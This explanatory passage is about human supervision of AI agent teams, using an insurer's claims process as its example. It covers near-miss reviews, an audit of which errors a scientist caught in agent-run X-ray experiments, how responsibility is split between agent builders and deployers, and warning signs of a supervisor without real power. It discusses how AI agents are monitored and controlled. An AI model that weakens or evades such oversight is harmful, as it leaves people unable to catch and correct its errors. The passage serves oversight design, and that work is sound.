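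Airlines investigate near misses, events that nearly caused an accident, because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. At the insurer, a wrong payment that somebody stopped during the two-hour hold is a near miss. The system worked if the manager stopped the payment because of an alarm, but if it was caught only because a colleague happened to recognise the customer's name, the next wrong payment will probably go out.

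*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed such a review can be. One scientist directed a team of agents through three X-ray experiments totalling more than 50 active hours. An automated audit then covered every message and traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third.

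The lead agent missed one error when it checked a setting but not its effect. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. But the scientist noticed on a map that the measurements still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent then corrected the program.

The audit used a model from Anthropic, whose software also ran the agents, so the researchers had two OpenAI models check chains of events that the audit had reconstructed. The OpenAI models confirmed between 79% and 94% of the chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86% of a smaller sample. The audit could count only errors that somebody eventually caught, so the 26% is not a share of all errors. The audit also covered only one scientist at one laboratory. An insurer would still have to plant faults to find out what its manager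 misses.

None of these methods has yet produced good evidence about people supervising groups of agents at work, so the insurer will learn more from its own tests than from average results reported elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

### Dividing responsibility

A failed test does not necessarily mean the human supervisor is at fault. The European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision should not serve to deflect accountability. Passi and Singh give the example of OpenAI, which told users they were always in control when it announced an agent for ChatGPT. They want to divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them, so that users do not have to make up for the failings of both.

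Builders should let users inspect and steer an agent's work, for example by letting them click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should give users the time, training and authority to act on what they see. Before buying a system, deployers should also insist on access to incident records and independent review, because a supplier has less reason to agree after something has gone wrong. Users are then responsible for using the powers they have and reporting what they cannot fix.

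Suppose the claims team pays $9,100 on a quote for $1,900. If the supplier's approval screen cannot show the original quote, the supplier bears much of the responsibility, and the insurer bears some for buying the screen. If the screen can show the quote but the insurer has given the manager nine hours of approvals in an eight-hour day, whoever set that workload is responsible. If the manager had the quote, the time and the authority, and approved the payment without looking, the manager is partly responsible too.

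Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents work together. The intake agent may come from one supplier and the assessment agent from another, and each supplier can show that its own agent followed instructions. The insurer connected the agents, so it should answer for what gets lost between them unless a contract gives that duty to somebody else.

Someone also has to be able to fix the cause of an error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A manager who corrects the same misread quote every week is doing real-time oversight well, but the insurer also needs a named person for systemic oversight, with the power to change the intake agent.

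### Recognising a supervisor without power

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system that others designed, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective supervision that help to identify such people. A supervisor needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. An exhausted supervisor may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on quick approvals may lack the right intentions.

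The insurer can look for the following signs:

- The manager has to ask another department before holding a payment.
- The manager sees the agents' summaries but cannot open the documents behind them.
- The expected number of decisions does not fit into the working day.
- Stopping the agents harms the manager's own performance figures.
- Executives change the agents' instructions without telling the manager.
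- After each incident, the only remedy is a reminder to be more careful.

Planted faults can show whether a manager who has never refused a payment is paying attention. The best evidence of the manager's authority over the agents is what happened the last time the manager stopped them. If a director restarted them within the hour without asking why they had been stopped, the manager lacks the authority to keep them stopped.
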